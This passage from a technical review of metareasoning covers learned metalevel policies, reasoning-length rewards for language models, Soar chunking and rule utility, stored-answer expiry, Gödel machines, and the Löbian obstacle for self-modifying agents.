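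Another option is to tell people the strategy in words, but computed strategies are often formulas that people can't follow. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) presents a program that translates them into flowcharts. The program records many of the strategy's decisions, groups similar ones, and searches for the largest set of groups that a simple and effective rule can describe. It then turns that rule into a flowchart. The flowcharts improved people's planning in three experiments on different three-step problems, and in a fourth they improved it more than feedback on performance did. The program deliberately drops the decisions that no simple rule can describe, so the translation is incomplete.

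### Learning to select computations by machine

The strategies in Consul and colleagues' experiments came from an extension of *Bayesian metalevel policy search*, which Callaway and colleagues introduced as a general way for a machine to learn a metalevel policy. It learns the weights for the compromise, mentioned earlier, between the myopic value and the value of perfect information. The method has an inner part, which the agent uses during each decision, and an outer part, which it runs beforehand:

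1. For each available computation, the agent calculates the myopic value (VOI₁), the value of perfect information about everything (VPI), and the value of perfect information about only those quantities that the computation bears on (VPI_sub).
2. It gives the computation the score *w*₁·VOI₁ + *w*₂·VPI + *w*₃·VPI_sub − *w*₄·cost. The first three weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weight on cost is at least 1, and can be higher to allow for the cost of computations that will follow.
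3. It runs the computation with the highest score, recalculates, and stops when no score is positive.
4. Beforehand, it tries different weights on many practice decisions and records the average net payoff of each set. A technique called Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to predict which weights are worth trying next.

The worked example of the safe and risky options shows how much a single weight can matter. Only one quantity is unknown in this example, so VPI and VPI_sub are equal and share one weight. Suppose this weight is 0.12, which leaves 0.88 for the myopic value, and the weight on cost is 1. As before, *d* is the number of successes minus failures, and each simulation costs 0.005.

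| *d* | Myopic value | Value of perfect information | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.029 | Simulate |
| 1 or −1 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.002 | Simulate |
| 2 or −2 | 0 | 0.033 | −0.001 | Stop |

This is the optimal policy, which nets 0.532. With a weight of 0, the agent follows the myopic rule and nets 0.523. With a weight of 0.2, it continues until *d* is 3 or −3 and nets 0.530. Any weight between 0.09 and 0.15 gives the best result, so the agent can find one by trial and error without working out the optimal policy.

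Callaway and colleagues tested the method on harder problems. When the agent only had to decide when to stop, the method performed within about 5% of the optimal policy at every cost of computation they tried. The table below gives the average net payoff for two further problems, choosing among two to five options and planning a path through a tree of hidden rewards. The figures for the planning problem are per step.

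| Method | Choosing among options | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for large trees |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered rule | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered rule did slightly better at choosing among options but lost its lead in planning, where one hidden reward affects many paths, because it assumes that options are separate. A standard deep reinforcement learning program reached only 0.58 on the first problem, even with more than five times as many practice decisions. It had to learn what was worth computing, whereas the other method was given three information values that already captured most of that information.

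None of these payoffs accounts for the resources that metareasoning uses. Callaway and colleagues did account for its time in a simulated emergency, where a manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each weather simulation of one city takes between fifteen minutes and sixteen hours. Their program took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation, so metareasoning reduced the number it could run by at most one, and it made better decisions than a manager who divided the simulations equally among the cities. Equal division is an easy baseline to beat, however, and the calculation leaves out the time spent learning the weights, which is reasonable if the agent will use them many times. The argument that learning ends the regress relies on the same assumption.

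The method has two main limitations. The agent needs an exact model of what its own computations do, and the time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. Consul and colleagues eased the second problem by splitting planning in two, with one policy for choosing a destination and another for finding a path to it. In eight hours, the original method could handle maps of up to 36 locations, and the split version handled 540. Splitting the planning reduced the payoff by less than 5% when destinations varied in value at least as much as the paths to them, but by about 10% when destinations varied only a third as much as the paths.

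### Language models that learn when reasoning pays

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a reward based on the value of computation. A model receives a question *x* with a known correct answer *y*, and writes a chain of reasoning *z* before answering. The reward for the chain is

log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*) − γ × length of *z*

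Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, with the chain in the first term and without it in the second. The constant γ is the amount subtracted for each token (a unit of text, roughly a short word) that the model writes. With the paper's value of 0.1, ten extra tokens raise the total only if they multiply the probability of the correct answer by more than about 2.7.

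In each of five rounds of training, the model writes four chains for every question. The procedure discards the chains that score below the average for their question and trains a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. This copy writes the chains for the next round. De Sabbata and colleagues compared the result with an earlier method, STaR, which keeps any chain that leads to a correct answer, however long. On tests of science, common sense, mathematics and logic, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote 171 tokens per question, compared with 223 under STaR, and one with 8 billion wrote 146, compared with 215. Accuracy was slightly higher in both cases, but the margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the models did equally well with about a quarter to a third less text.

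The reward resembles the value of a computation more closely than the training does. The reward's second term, the probability of the correct answer without any reasoning, is the same for all four chains written for a question, so it cancels out when the procedure compares each chain with their average. The comparison then favours chains that make the correct answer likely in few tokens. Even if answering at once would have been best for some question, the procedure still trains on the best-scoring of the four chains. The model learns to reason efficiently, but the training never directly compares reasoning with not reasoning.

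De Sabbata and colleagues checked whether their models had learned to adapt or merely to write less. They called a question easy if the original model could answer it correctly without reasoning, and found that training widened the difference in output length between easy and hard questions, to about 50% in the smaller model. This suggests that the models did adapt, though perhaps only coarsely. The original models did badly on mathematics and logic without reasoning, so many of the hard questions came from those two tests. A model that had only learned to write more for mathematics than for common sense would show a similar difference.

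Researchers have since also tried learning the preference outside the model that does the reasoning, as in Oh and Lee's monitor. A designer can retrain or remove the monitor without changing the reasoning model. De Sabbata and colleagues' training spreads the preference through the parameters that also store the model's other knowledge, so a designer can't remove it by deleting a single entry.

### What remains after the problem is solved

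An agent that has learned the weight 0.12 will use it to decide when to stop in every later problem, even if it remembers none of the decisions it learned from. This can be an advantage. If the penalty for each simulation falls from 0.005 to 0.001, the same weight makes the agent continue until *d* is 5 or −5, which is again the optimal policy. Callaway and colleagues relied on this kind of transfer in the tornado problem, where they learned one set of weights for 20 cities and used it for 10 and for 30.

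Whether a preference for a strategy transfers to a new problem depends on what that problem shares with the old ones. "Choose a destination and never reconsider" was good advice on Consul and colleagues' first network, but someone who followed it on the map with the hidden 1,500-point loss would incur that loss one time in ten.

A learned preference can also prevent an agent from discovering that the preference is out of date. Suppose the dispatcher has learned that comparing whole routes takes half an hour when there are forty stops, so it always sends the van to the nearest stop instead. The company then buys a faster computer, which could do the comparison in three minutes. The dispatcher still predicts thirty minutes and so avoids the comparison. Because it corrects a prediction only after using the strategy, the error can last indefinitely. The dispatcher can avoid this by occasionally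 running the comparison even when it expects that doing so will waste time.

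## Turning finished reasoning into stored rules

An agent that has learned which strategy to use still has to carry it out. The dispatcher that always sends the van to the nearest remaining stop has to work out which stop is nearest every time. It could save that effort too by storing its conclusions and reusing them when the same situation returns, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same situation. The dispatcher will rarely reuse a conclusion if it requires too close a match, but too loose a match will lead it to apply old conclusions on mornings when fresh reasoning would have produced different ones.

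### Chunking in Soar

Soar is a long-running system for building agents. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes it as a fixed set of computational building blocks for agents whose abilities approach those of humans. A Soar agent's knowledge of how to act consists of if-then rules. Each rule takes effect, or "fires", when its conditions match the agent's working memory, a short-term description of the current situation. Some rules propose actions, and others express preferences among them.

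Soar makes new rules by *chunking*, which Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of its manual, sets out in detail. Suppose the dispatcher runs on Soar, and one wet morning its list includes a stop north of the river:

1. **Impasse.** The dispatcher's rules propose the river road and the bridge, but no rule prefers either. Soar can't select a route, so it has reached an impasse.
2. **Subgoal.** Soar automatically sets up a subgoal, which is to resolve the impasse. The dispatcher can use everything it knows here. It infers that the river road will flood and that the bridge leads to the northern stop.
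3. **Result.** It concludes that the bridge is better and adds this preference to the original situation, which ends the impasse.
4. **Tracing back.** Soar has recorded each rule that fired in the subgoal and the facts it matched. It finds the rule that produced the result, then the rules that produced that rule's inputs, and so on, until it reaches facts that were there before the impasse. These are the rain, the northern stop and the two proposed routes. The dispatcher may also have inferred that the market would be busy, but the result didn't depend on this, so Soar leaves it out.
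5. **New rule.** Soar replaces particular objects with variables wherever the reasoning would have worked for other objects too. It then stores a rule that prefers the bridge whenever it is raining and there is a stop north of the river.

On the next wet morning this rule fires at once and no impasse occurs.

How useful the rule is depends largely on how the agent replaces objects with variables. Soar used to keep most of the exact values it had seen. After subtracting 7 from 0 in one column of a subtraction problem and borrowing from the columns to the left, it would learn a rule for exactly those digits. The current method also examines the rules behind each step, so it can distinguish values that had to be exact from those that only had to satisfy some relation, such as one digit being smaller than another. An agent that learned 1,263 subtraction rules under the old method learns eight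 under the new one.

*The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) describes chunking as a process that adds rules but never deletes or changes them. An agent that learns this way also can't read its own rules: it can observe what they put into working memory, but not their conditions. It can therefore acquire a lasting habit without being able to find out what the habit is, so it falls well short of Doyle's program that describes itself.

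### Learning from a single explained example

Chunking resembles a more general method called explanation-based learning. The two aren't identical, but Rosenbloom and Laird show how they correspond in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*. Most methods for learning a general concept look for what many examples share, but an explanation-based method needs only one example. It proves from the agent's existing knowledge that the example fits the concept, then keeps the features that the proof used.

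Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, specify four inputs, which they illustrate with the problem of learning when it is safe to stack one object on another:

- The *goal concept* defines what the agent is to recognize. Stacking *x* on *y* is safe if *y* isn't fragile or if *x* is lighter than *y*.
- The *example* is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, sitting on a blue end table.
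- The *domain theory* is the agent's general knowledge. An object's weight is its volume times its density, an object is lighter than another if its weight is less, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
- The *operationality criterion* specifies the terms in which the agent must express the new rule. Here they are the directly given features, such as volume, density and type of object, together with simple comparisons of numbers.

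The agent first explains why the box can safely be stacked on the end table. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the end table weighs 5, so the box is lighter. This proof uses the box's volume and density and the fact that the other object is an end table, but not the colour of either object, so the agent drops the colours.

The agent must then find out how far the numbers could change without breaking the proof. It goes back through the proof from the goal concept with variables in place of the two objects:

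1. Stacking *x* on *y* is safe if *x* is lighter than *y*.
2. *x* is lighter than *y* if the weight of *x* is less than the weight of *y*.
3. The weight of *x* is its volume times its density, and the weight of *y* is 5 if *y* is an end table.

Combining these gives the new rule that stacking *x* on *y* is safe if *y* is an end table and the volume of *x* times its density is less than 5. The rule covers a blue crate weighing 4 as well as the original box. It doesn't cover stacking on a stone floor, which is safe because the floor isn't fragile. The rule misses this case because the agent follows only the branch of the definition that the example satisfied.

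The domain theory already implies everything in the new rule. Mitchell and colleagues remark that without the operationality criterion, the agent would have nothing to learn, because the original definition was already correct. The agent gains a form of the definition that it can apply quickly. If the domain theory is right and the rule follows from it, the rule can make the agent faster but can't change any of its decisions.

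The default weight shows how easily this fails. An agent normally uses a default only when it has no better figure. Suppose it later learns that a small end table weighs 2. The full reasoning would now reject a crate weighing 4, but the compiled rule would accept it, because the rule checks only that the object is an end table. The original proof relied on the agent not knowing the table's weight, and the rule omits that condition.

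### When a compiled rule decides differently

According to Soar's manual, a compiled rule is correct if, with the rule switched off, the agent would reach an impasse, repeat the original reasoning and produce exactly the same result. A rule is *overgeneral* if it can fire in situations where the original reasoning would not have occurred. A designer can test a rule by disabling it on a sample of cases and comparing the outcomes, but each comparison uses the thinking time the rule was meant to save.

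The most common trouble comes from reasoning that relied on something being absent. Suppose that in its subgoal the dispatcher lists the problems with the bridge, finds none and so chooses it. Soar can trace a fact to the rule that produced it, but it can't trace why a fact is missing from the subgoal. It therefore leaves the absence of problems out of the stored rule's conditions, and on the next wet morning the rule sends the van to the bridge even if there are roadworks on it. If the dispatcher had instead checked for roadworks in its description of the original situation, Soar could have included their absence as a condition.

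Soar has a filter that prevents learning from reasoning of the first kind, but it is off by default. Many agents test for absences harmlessly, and in some of them the filter would block every new rule.

A condition can also go missing because the agent never tested it explicitly. An agent may try an action only after rejecting all the others, so the order in which it considers its options partly justifies the result. Suppose the dispatcher considers the ferry last and chooses it when both roads are closed. A rule compiled from that decision might recommend the ferry without requiring the roads to be closed, because the closures influenced the order of the search and not the final step. Soar can trace these influences and add them as conditions, which makes the rules narrower, but this setting is also off by default.

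Facts that the agent recalls from long-term memory raise a similar problem. If the dispatcher recalls during a subgoal that the bridge takes 20 minutes, Soar treats the figure as part of the subgoal and leaves it out of the rule's conditions. The rule will still fire even if the dispatcher later corrects the figure to 40 minutes. Some designers omit such facts on purpose. An agent that learns a task from instructions should eventually be able to do it without them, so a rule that required the instructions to be present would be useless. In such cases, the manual advises making the reasoning test the features of the situation that the instructions refer to, so that at least these features become conditions.

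Soar never compiles reasoning in which it chose a step at random. The reasoning might have gone differently, so no fixed rule could reproduce what Soar would have done.

Even a rule that always produces an acceptable decision can produce a worse one than fresh reasoning would. Clark and Holte called this the *masking effect*. Tambe and Rosenbloom studied it in *On Masking Effect* (1993), using a simulated world where one agent has to reach a destination while another pursues it. In one case the fleeing agent planned a path to a hiding place behind a wall and stored the plan as rules. In a later, similar chase it followed the stored plan and hid successfully, but it ran past a closer hiding place that it would have found by planning again. Psychologists have known of the same tendency in people, which they call *Einstellung*, since the 1940s.

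The masking effect is harder to correct than an outright error. Many systems repair an overgeneral rule when it leads to failure, but here the agent still succeeds in hiding, only later than it could have, so it has no reason to look for a better plan.

### When a rule costs more than it saves

A correct rule can still be a bad one to keep. The agent has to check whether the rule applies, and it pays for that check even when the answer is no. In Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, the condition for a useful rule is that its accumulated benefits exceed the accumulated cost of testing it. Per decision, this gives

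utility = saving when the rule applies × how often it applies − cost of checking it

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds of reasoning when it applies and takes 5 milliseconds to check. If it applies to one decision in 50, it saves an average of 4 milliseconds per decision, which is less than the 5 spent checking. If it applies to one decision in 20, it saves 10, for a net gain of 5. The break-even point is one in 40. The dispatcher's rule about rain might therefore be worth checking in November but not in July, when it applies less often.

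The formula includes only time, which is enough if the rule never changes a decision. If it sometimes does, the loss in decision quality must be subtracted from the time saved. Suppose the rule that applies one time in 20 leads to slightly worse routes, and the average harm is equivalent to 120 milliseconds of delay per use. The net saving is then only 80 milliseconds per use, or 4 per decision, and the gain of 5 milliseconds per decision becomes a loss of 1.

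Steven Minton built this test into PRODIGY, a problem-solving program that learned rules for controlling its own search. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991) summarizes the results from Minton's 1988 book. PRODIGY estimated the utility of each new rule while solving problems and discarded those that took more time to check than they saved, which left about 20% of them. With the remaining rules, it solved problems two to three times faster than without any in three areas: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. It was nearly as fast as with rules written by hand. Minton found that discarding rules and simplifying each one to make it faster to check were both critical to the improvement.

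Most of the useful rules came from explaining why a choice had failed or why two goals had interfered with each other, and few came from explaining successes. Zito-Wolf is cautious about generalizing from this. PRODIGY could learn from a success only if it had solved the whole problem, but it had more freedom to learn from failures, so it may have had fewer successes to learn from. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* offers another account, in which the method depends on finding explanations that aren't recursive, meaning they don't repeat the same kind of step an indefinite number of times. Zito-Wolf says that explanations of success tend to be recursive, unlike explanations of failure. The imbalance would then come from the problems rather than from learning in general.

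A rule's utility is harder to estimate than the formula implies, because several rules can produce the same saving. If two rules would both prevent the same piece of reasoning, the saving is lost only when both are removed. Zito-Wolf notes that ineffective rules can reduce the savings credited to good ones, which makes PRODIGY's utility estimates for the good ones inaccurate. Measuring performance with and without a whole set of rules avoids this problem but takes longer.

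### Rules that are expensive to check

The 5 milliseconds in the example can vary, even for the same rule. Tambe and colleagues measured the effects of chunking on eight small tasks in Soar, most of them puzzles. After chunking, the agent needed far fewer actions in every task, where an action is a single change that a rule makes to working memory. But each action took longer because Soar had new rules to check.

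| Task | Reduction in the number of actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 times |
| Water jug | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.2 times |
| Farmer | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 times | 7 times | 0.99 times |
| Grid | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 times |
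| Two queens | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 times |
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 times |

The agent became slower overall on the last four tasks. After learning only five rules, it took four times as long on the magic square. Tambe and colleagues found no other tasks like these four among several dozen that researchers had run on Soar, so the problem is uncommon, but a designer can't rule it out in advance.

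The cause is how Soar checks a rule. To check a rule that matches a route of ten streets starting from the van's position, Soar has to find streets that fit the first condition, then streets that continue from each of those, and so on. If every junction leads to three others, there may be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to fill in the ten conditions. Checking the rule is itself a search, and the time it takes grows with the number of partial matches. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case quickly.

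When the agent runs such a search in a subgoal, it can use what it knows to skip hopeless streets. It can't control rule matching this way, because matching is a fixed process that always runs to completion. Compiling its reasoning can therefore move a search into rule matching, where the agent can't choose which computations to run.

Tambe and colleagues restrict the language in which Soar expresses its rules, so that the time needed to check a rule grows only in proportion to its length. The designer then has to describe some tasks in a more cumbersome way. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* instead traces much of the computation needed to check learned rules to the learning procedure, which introduces work that the original reasoning didn't require. Once the designer removes this extra work, checking a learned rule takes no more computation than the reasoning it replaces. Even so, an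 agent may check a rule on many occasions when it wouldn't have done the reasoning at all.

### When a stored answer expires

A stored result can also become outdated, sometimes quickly, if the world changes after the agent stores it. In the worked example with the safe and risky options, an agent that stopped simulating at *d* = 2 can store the answer "take the risky option", which is worth 0.6. Suppose the agent meets the same option in one episode after another, and before each new episode there is a 5% chance that the option gets a new quality, again equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3.

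After *k* episodes, the chance that the quality has never changed is 0.95 to the power *k*. If it hasn't changed, the stored answer is still worth 0.6. Otherwise the risky option is worth 0.5 on average. The expected value of the stored answer is therefore

0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ

Fresh deliberation about an unknown option has a net value of 0.532. The stored answer is worth more than that through the 22nd episode, when its value is 0.5324, but drops below it at the 23rd, to 0.5307.

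This comparison is too kind to the stored answer, however. The figure of 0.532 assumes that the option is equally likely to be good or bad, but an option that recently looked good is probably still good, which also raises the payoff from deliberating about it again. An agent that forgot its results straight after storing the answer, and simulated the same option afresh, would average 0.582. The correct comparison for this option is in the last two columns:

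| Episodes since storing the answer | Chance that the quality is unchanged | Value of the stored answer | Value of deliberating afresh about the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.582 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.581 | 0.573 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.566 | 0.565 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.563 | 0.564 |
| 22 | 0.32 | 0.532 | 0.548 |

The stored answer now remains the better choice for only eight episodes. If the agent can reuse the new answer, it should deliberate again even sooner, because the effort of finding that answer is spread over later episodes. If it will reuse the new answer just once, deliberating again is already very slightly better at the fourth episode.

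The opposite answer, "take the safe option", goes out of date just as fast, but the agent doesn't notice. Suppose the agent stopped at *d* = −2 and stored that answer. From the ninth episode on, deliberating again would be the better choice. But the safe option always yields 0.5, so the agent, like the dispatcher that never retries comparing whole routes, gets no evidence that its answer is out of date.

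An agent can do better still by storing its evidence with the answer. As time passes, it can gradually move the odds back towards even and resume simulating from there, instead of either trusting the old answer completely or starting again. The dispatcher would store the date of each driving time and the number of trips it is based on, along with the 34-minute figure.

An expiry date works when change is gradual or its timing is unknown. If the agent can observe what would make a stored answer unsuitable, it can check for that when it retrieves the answer. Tambe and Rosenbloom propose two checks in sequence. For an agent fleeing a pursuer, the first is a quick, crude check of whether the agent now knows the pursuer's location, which it didn't know when it made the plan. If it does, the agent runs a slower, more exact check, such as simulating the stored path to see whether the pursuer could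 intercept it. The agent plans again only if the path fails both checks.

The slower check isn't always worth having. Let *D* be the cost of planning again, *S* the cost of an exact check that clears the old plan and *F* the cost of one that rejects it. When the quick check has raised a false alarm, the exact check saves *D* − *S*. When the alarm was justified, the exact check adds *F* to the cost of planning again. The exact check therefore pays as long as the proportion of justified alarms is below

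(*D* − *S*) / (*F* + *D* − *S*)

On one path-planning problem, *D* was 340 cycles of the simulation, *S* was 30 and *F* was 11, so the exact check was worthwhile unless more than 96% of alarms were justified. The quick check's alarms were justified much less often than that. These figures come from a few problems in one simulated world, but the formula applies wherever checking an old plan takes less time than making a new one.

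### Networks and skill libraries

Many current systems store the results of reasoning in a neural network, which is called *distillation*. DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero played against itself, running a search at each move. It then trained its network to predict which moves the search would favour, and the improved network guided the next round of searches. Each round stored the results of searching in a form the program could use without searching.

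A network avoids the problem of rules that take a lot of computation to use. Tambe and colleagues set the ideal for Soar that the time per action should stay constant however much the agent learns. A network of fixed size meets this ideal because it needs the same amount of computation to produce an answer whether it has learned from ten searches or ten million.

In exchange, the designer gives up the link between a conclusion and its conditions. Soar includes a condition in a rule because the result depended on it, whereas a network responds to patterns that went together with good moves in its training. Mitchell and colleagues contrast their own method with methods of this kind, which generalize from similarities among many examples and can't justify the generalizations they produce. The designer has no list of conditions to inspect, but can still apply the standard from Soar's manual by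 running the full search on a sample of positions and checking how often the network agrees with it. AlphaGo Zero did something similar during play, using the network's suggestions to direct a search instead of simply following them.

Agents built on language models often store what they have learned as text or code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, writes a short program for each new task, tests it in the game, and keeps it in a *skill library* if it works. When a new task comes up, Voyager retrieves the programs whose descriptions most resemble the task. Other agents save advice for themselves, such as a shortcut for a type of algebra problem, and add it to the prompt when a similar problem appears.

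A designer can read such a library and delete entries from it, which is an advantage over a network or Soar's hidden rules. But similarity between descriptions is a weak test of whether a skill applies. A program for crossing a river may have worked because the agent happened to be carrying a boat. Unless the agent records that fact, it may retrieve the program when it has no boat. The agent can't easily trace these conditions the way Soar does, because a language model's reasoning leaves no reliable record of which facts each step depended on. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so Soar's rule against compiling random choices would exclude almost everything they produce.

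The utility formula also applies to saved text, with tokens in place of time. Suppose a saved piece of advice adds 60 tokens to every prompt and saves the model 1,500 tokens of reasoning when it is relevant. It reduces total token use only if it is relevant to more than one in 25 prompts. An agent that retrieves advice selectively adds it to fewer prompts, but retrieval requires extra computation and may return the wrong entry.

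Testing a skill once, when the agent saves it, shows only that it worked in that situation. A more careful design would also record what the agent had and knew at that point, when it last used the skill successfully, and what the skill was for. The agent could then retest the skill after a set time, or occasionally disable it, reason from scratch, and compare the results.

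## Rewriting a procedure only after proving that it helps

A dispatcher that retests its saved skills still depends on the code that schedules the tests and reads the results. The last of its five changes alters that code. Suppose the dispatcher is considering an edit that would stop it from ever simulating a route whose first estimate is poor. The edit would save time every morning, but on some mornings the dispatcher would miss the best route. A cautious designer could let the dispatcher make such an edit only after proving that it will do better with the edit than without it.

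### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that works this way and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself. Its program has two parts. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning or planning algorithm. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for a rewrite of the program together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

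The proofs start from axioms that the designer writes into the initial program, along with the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms state what each instruction and each outward action costs, and which inputs count as reward.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond. They can be as weak as the assumption that the inputs follow some computable probability distribution.
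- Initial-state axioms describe the machine's starting memory, including its own code. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- Utility axioms define the goal, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The machine may rewrite itself only after proving a *target theorem* of this form:

*u*(switch to the new program at time *t*) > *u*(keep running the current program at time *t*)

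Here *u* is the utility function, which accounts for the resources that all computation uses. The time *t* lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. The machine doesn't switch if it isn't ready by *t*.

The target theorem is a statement about the value of computation. The current program would keep looking for other rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the net benefit of that search. Proving the theorem therefore means proving that further search before switching has negative value, which is the stopping condition from the worked example with the safe and risky options. Unlike a metalevel policy, which can rely on an estimate of that value, a Gödel machine must prove that it is negative before switching.

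Suppose the dispatcher has 100 mornings left, and a proposed rewrite would gain 2 points each morning. The dispatcher's axioms also imply that the proof searcher, if left running, will find a rewrite worth 3 points a morning after ten mornings. If the first rewrite deletes the proof searcher, it gains 200 points in total, while waiting gains 270, so the target theorem is false. If it leaves the searcher in place, the dispatcher gains 20 points in the first ten mornings and 270 afterwards, so it should switch at once. A myopic rule would compare the first rewrite only with never rewriting, and would accept both versions.

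The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it first proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. Doyle predicted this conservatism, though without the requirement of a proof. The same rule permits some drastic changes. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, if the best policy in its environment is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible.

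### What the optimality claim covers

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", provided that its axioms are consistent. He means only that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. A much better program may exist that the searcher would never find, or would find too late to be useful.

A second theorem concerns the speed of the search. The initial searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, and gives each one running time in proportion to a probability that the designer assigned in advance. In round *i*, a technique with probability *P* may run for 2ⁱ × *P* steps. A technique that has a probability of 1/1,024 and needs 1,000 steps will therefore finish in round 20, when the searcher may have spent about two million steps on all the techniques together. The search is "asymptotically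 optimal" because this slowdown, roughly 2,000 times here, doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, though it does grow exponentially with the length of the technique. The machine can later replace the searcher with a faster one, but it has to find the first proof with the slow one.

Some useful rewrites will have no proof that they help. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a usable set of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also miss proofs that are too long. People often adopt improvements they can't prove because the improvements worked when they tried them. This weakens Schmidhuber's argument that the limits of proof shouldn't worry anyone, since people can't do much either when no proof exists. A Gödel machine can also use observations as facts in its proofs, for example that the van was late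 on 40 of the last 50 mornings, but it needs an environment axiom that connects past mornings with future ones before it can conclude anything about tomorrow.

The theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, but they must also be true. Suppose one axiom sets the duration of a simulation at three seconds, but the dispatcher now runs on a computer that needs a tenth of a second. The axioms are still consistent, so the dispatcher could validly prove that it should stop simulating poor routes, and stopping would leave it worse off.

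Schmidhuber's paper describes a design and proves theorems about it, but reports no experiments on a working Gödel machine. It does report practical work on an earlier kind of self-modifying learner, which periodically undid any changes that hadn't been followed by faster reward. That learner solved a complex task in an environment it could only partly observe, but it judged its changes by results rather than by proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes AI's recent successes to a shift from logic to statistical learning, and presents this as a wider difficulty for proof-based agents.

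### Why anyone would insist on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied *tiling agents* in a 2013 draft. These agents approve the construction of successors much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky (2013) announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he defended proof by arguing that it adds no separate chance of failure at each rewrite.

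If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To keep the total risk over a million rewrites below 1%, the risk of each must be no more than about 1 in 100 million. To show this by testing, with 95% confidence, each rewrite would have to pass about 300 million trials without a failure. Proofs that share the same axioms also share the risk that those axioms are false. If that risk is 1%, it is still 1% after a million rewrites.

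Yudkowsky limits the argument to changes that could be catastrophic, such as edits to code that represents the goals, and to early stages when self-modification happens inside a highly predictable computer chip. But chips sometimes fail, and Schmidhuber concedes that on real hardware a theorem is only true with some probability, which brings back a small risk at every step. Error checking can make that risk tiny, but the risk from a mistaken assumption about traffic is harder to reduce.

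### The Löbian obstacle

The most direct way to build a proof-based tiling agent fails. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a proof system *T*, that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. The successor may be faster or know more, so the first agent can't list its future actions and check each one. It has to argue in general terms that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only when *T* proves the action safe. This argument assumes that whatever *T* proves about safety is true, and the agent must prove that assumption within *T*.

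A theorem published by Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out. Let *P* be any statement, such as "the flooded tunnel is safe", and suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. A proof is something that *T* can verify, so *T* also proves "*T* proves *L*".
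2. *L* and "*T* proves *L*" together imply *P*, so *T* proves *P*.
3. These two steps show that if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself.
4. By the assumption about *P*, *T* can go on to conclude that if *T* proves *L*, then *P*. But this is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*.
5. By the first two steps, *T* proves *P*.

The argument used no facts about the tunnel, so it applies to any statement. *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. A system that could prove this for every statement would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The agent therefore can't approve its successor this way unless it can already prove that every action the successor might take is safe, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

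The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once they can express sentences like *L*. Many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use these logics. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

The obstacle also bears on the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber holds that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects, so the levels of metareasoning collapse into one, which would end the regress that Conlisk described. But if a rewrite's only benefit is a faster proof searcher, so that later rewrites arrive sooner, it helps only if those later rewrites are improvements. The machine's general reason for expecting them to be improvements is that the searcher will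 have proved it, so the machine seems to need the kind of trust in its own proofs that Löb's theorem rules out. A rewrite that helps by leaving more time for acting doesn't raise this problem.

### Partial solutions

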